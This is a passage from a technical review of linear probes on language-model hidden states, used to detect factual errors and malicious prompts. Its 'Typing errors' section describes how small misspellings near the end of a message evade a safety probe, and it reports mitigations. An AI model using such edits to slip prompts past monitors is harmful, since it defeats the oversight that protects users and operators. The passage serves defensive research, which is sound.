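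The study doesn't include EigenScore, but the two identical "Canberra" and "Sydney" examples show that EigenScore has the same weakness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds a similar gap on the popular myths in TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 and probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

To detect repeated errors better, Tan and colleagues have a second model read the answer and combine a probe on its hidden states with the original probe. This raised the average on repeated errors from 0.807 to 0.864, and from 0.749 to 0.828 when the training questions came from the other set. Different models rarely repeat the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

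The second model may contribute mostly its own knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states. Even a 3-billion-parameter checker reached 0.813 by itself, close to the 0.825 of a probe on the model that wrote the answers.

### Typing errors

Small changes to the text can also disrupt a probe. *Latent Undertow* tests this with probes that detect malicious prompts rather than factual errors. In three models, replacing one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard rotated the hidden state at the altered token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees. A 50-degree rotation moves a vector by about 85 per cent of its length. The effect fell below 15 per cent of its original size within about ten tokens.

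A linear probe on the last token of the user's message is vulnerable to typing errors near the end. The researchers made about three small edits per message, such as misspelling the last word or replacing a question mark with a full stop. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting AUROC alone would have hidden most of the decline.

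The most effective fix for this probe was to read the hidden state later, at the end of an appended fixed text of about 30 tokens. The researchers trained and applied the probe there, then discarded the added text so that it couldn't affect the model's reply. With this change, the same typing errors lowered detection by only 0.6 points. Training on messages with typing errors still left a loss of 3.7 points, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the original position didn't help.

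Combining several tokens also worked for errors near the end, but it worked less well when every second word was misspelled. The misspellings lowered the linear probe's score by 6.9 points and lowered the score of a network that averaged over the whole message by 16.8 points.

Changing a letter in the input hardly changed the length (norm) of the hidden state, so a statistic based on the norm would be stable under typing errors. This stability would be useful only if the norm also detected what one is looking for. *Latent Undertow* doesn't test any fixed statistic.

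Prompts from a new source reduced the linear probe's performance more than typing errors did. When the researchers trained the probe on 28 datasets and tested it on a 29th, its AUROC averaged 0.81 on the seven datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts. The appended text raised the probe's detection rate on these datasets from 38.9 to 47.2 per cent, but didn't reduce the further drop caused by typing errors.

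### Labels from the new data

If the hidden states still contain a signal, researchers can train a new probe on labeled examples from the new data. In the calculation with even noise, the old direction had an AUROC of 0.57 after the shift turned. By the earlier formula for the difference of means, a new probe would need about 60 labeled examples to match that AUROC and about 1,000 to reach 0.73.

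Real hidden states can be easier to learn from. Srey and colleagues find that probes on Qwen3-8B become useful with about 128 to 256 labeled answers from the same dataset and improve modestly with more. But Lee and colleagues' adapted probes for Mistral-7B averaged only 0.703 after 500 labels from the new dataset, so a few hundred labels don't always restore the original performance.

Probes can instead be trained on many kinds of data from the start. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of false statement. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. This shows that a shared direction exists, but it doesn't show that the probe would work on a kind of falsehood it wasn't trained on.

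If errors are rare, collecting enough of them also requires grading many more answers than are used as labeled examples. When a model is wrong one time in ten, 256 randomly chosen answers contain about 26 errors, and collecting 128 errors means grading about 1,280 answers. Srey and colleagues graded answers with a language model, which is cheaper than employing people but adds its own mistakes to the labels.
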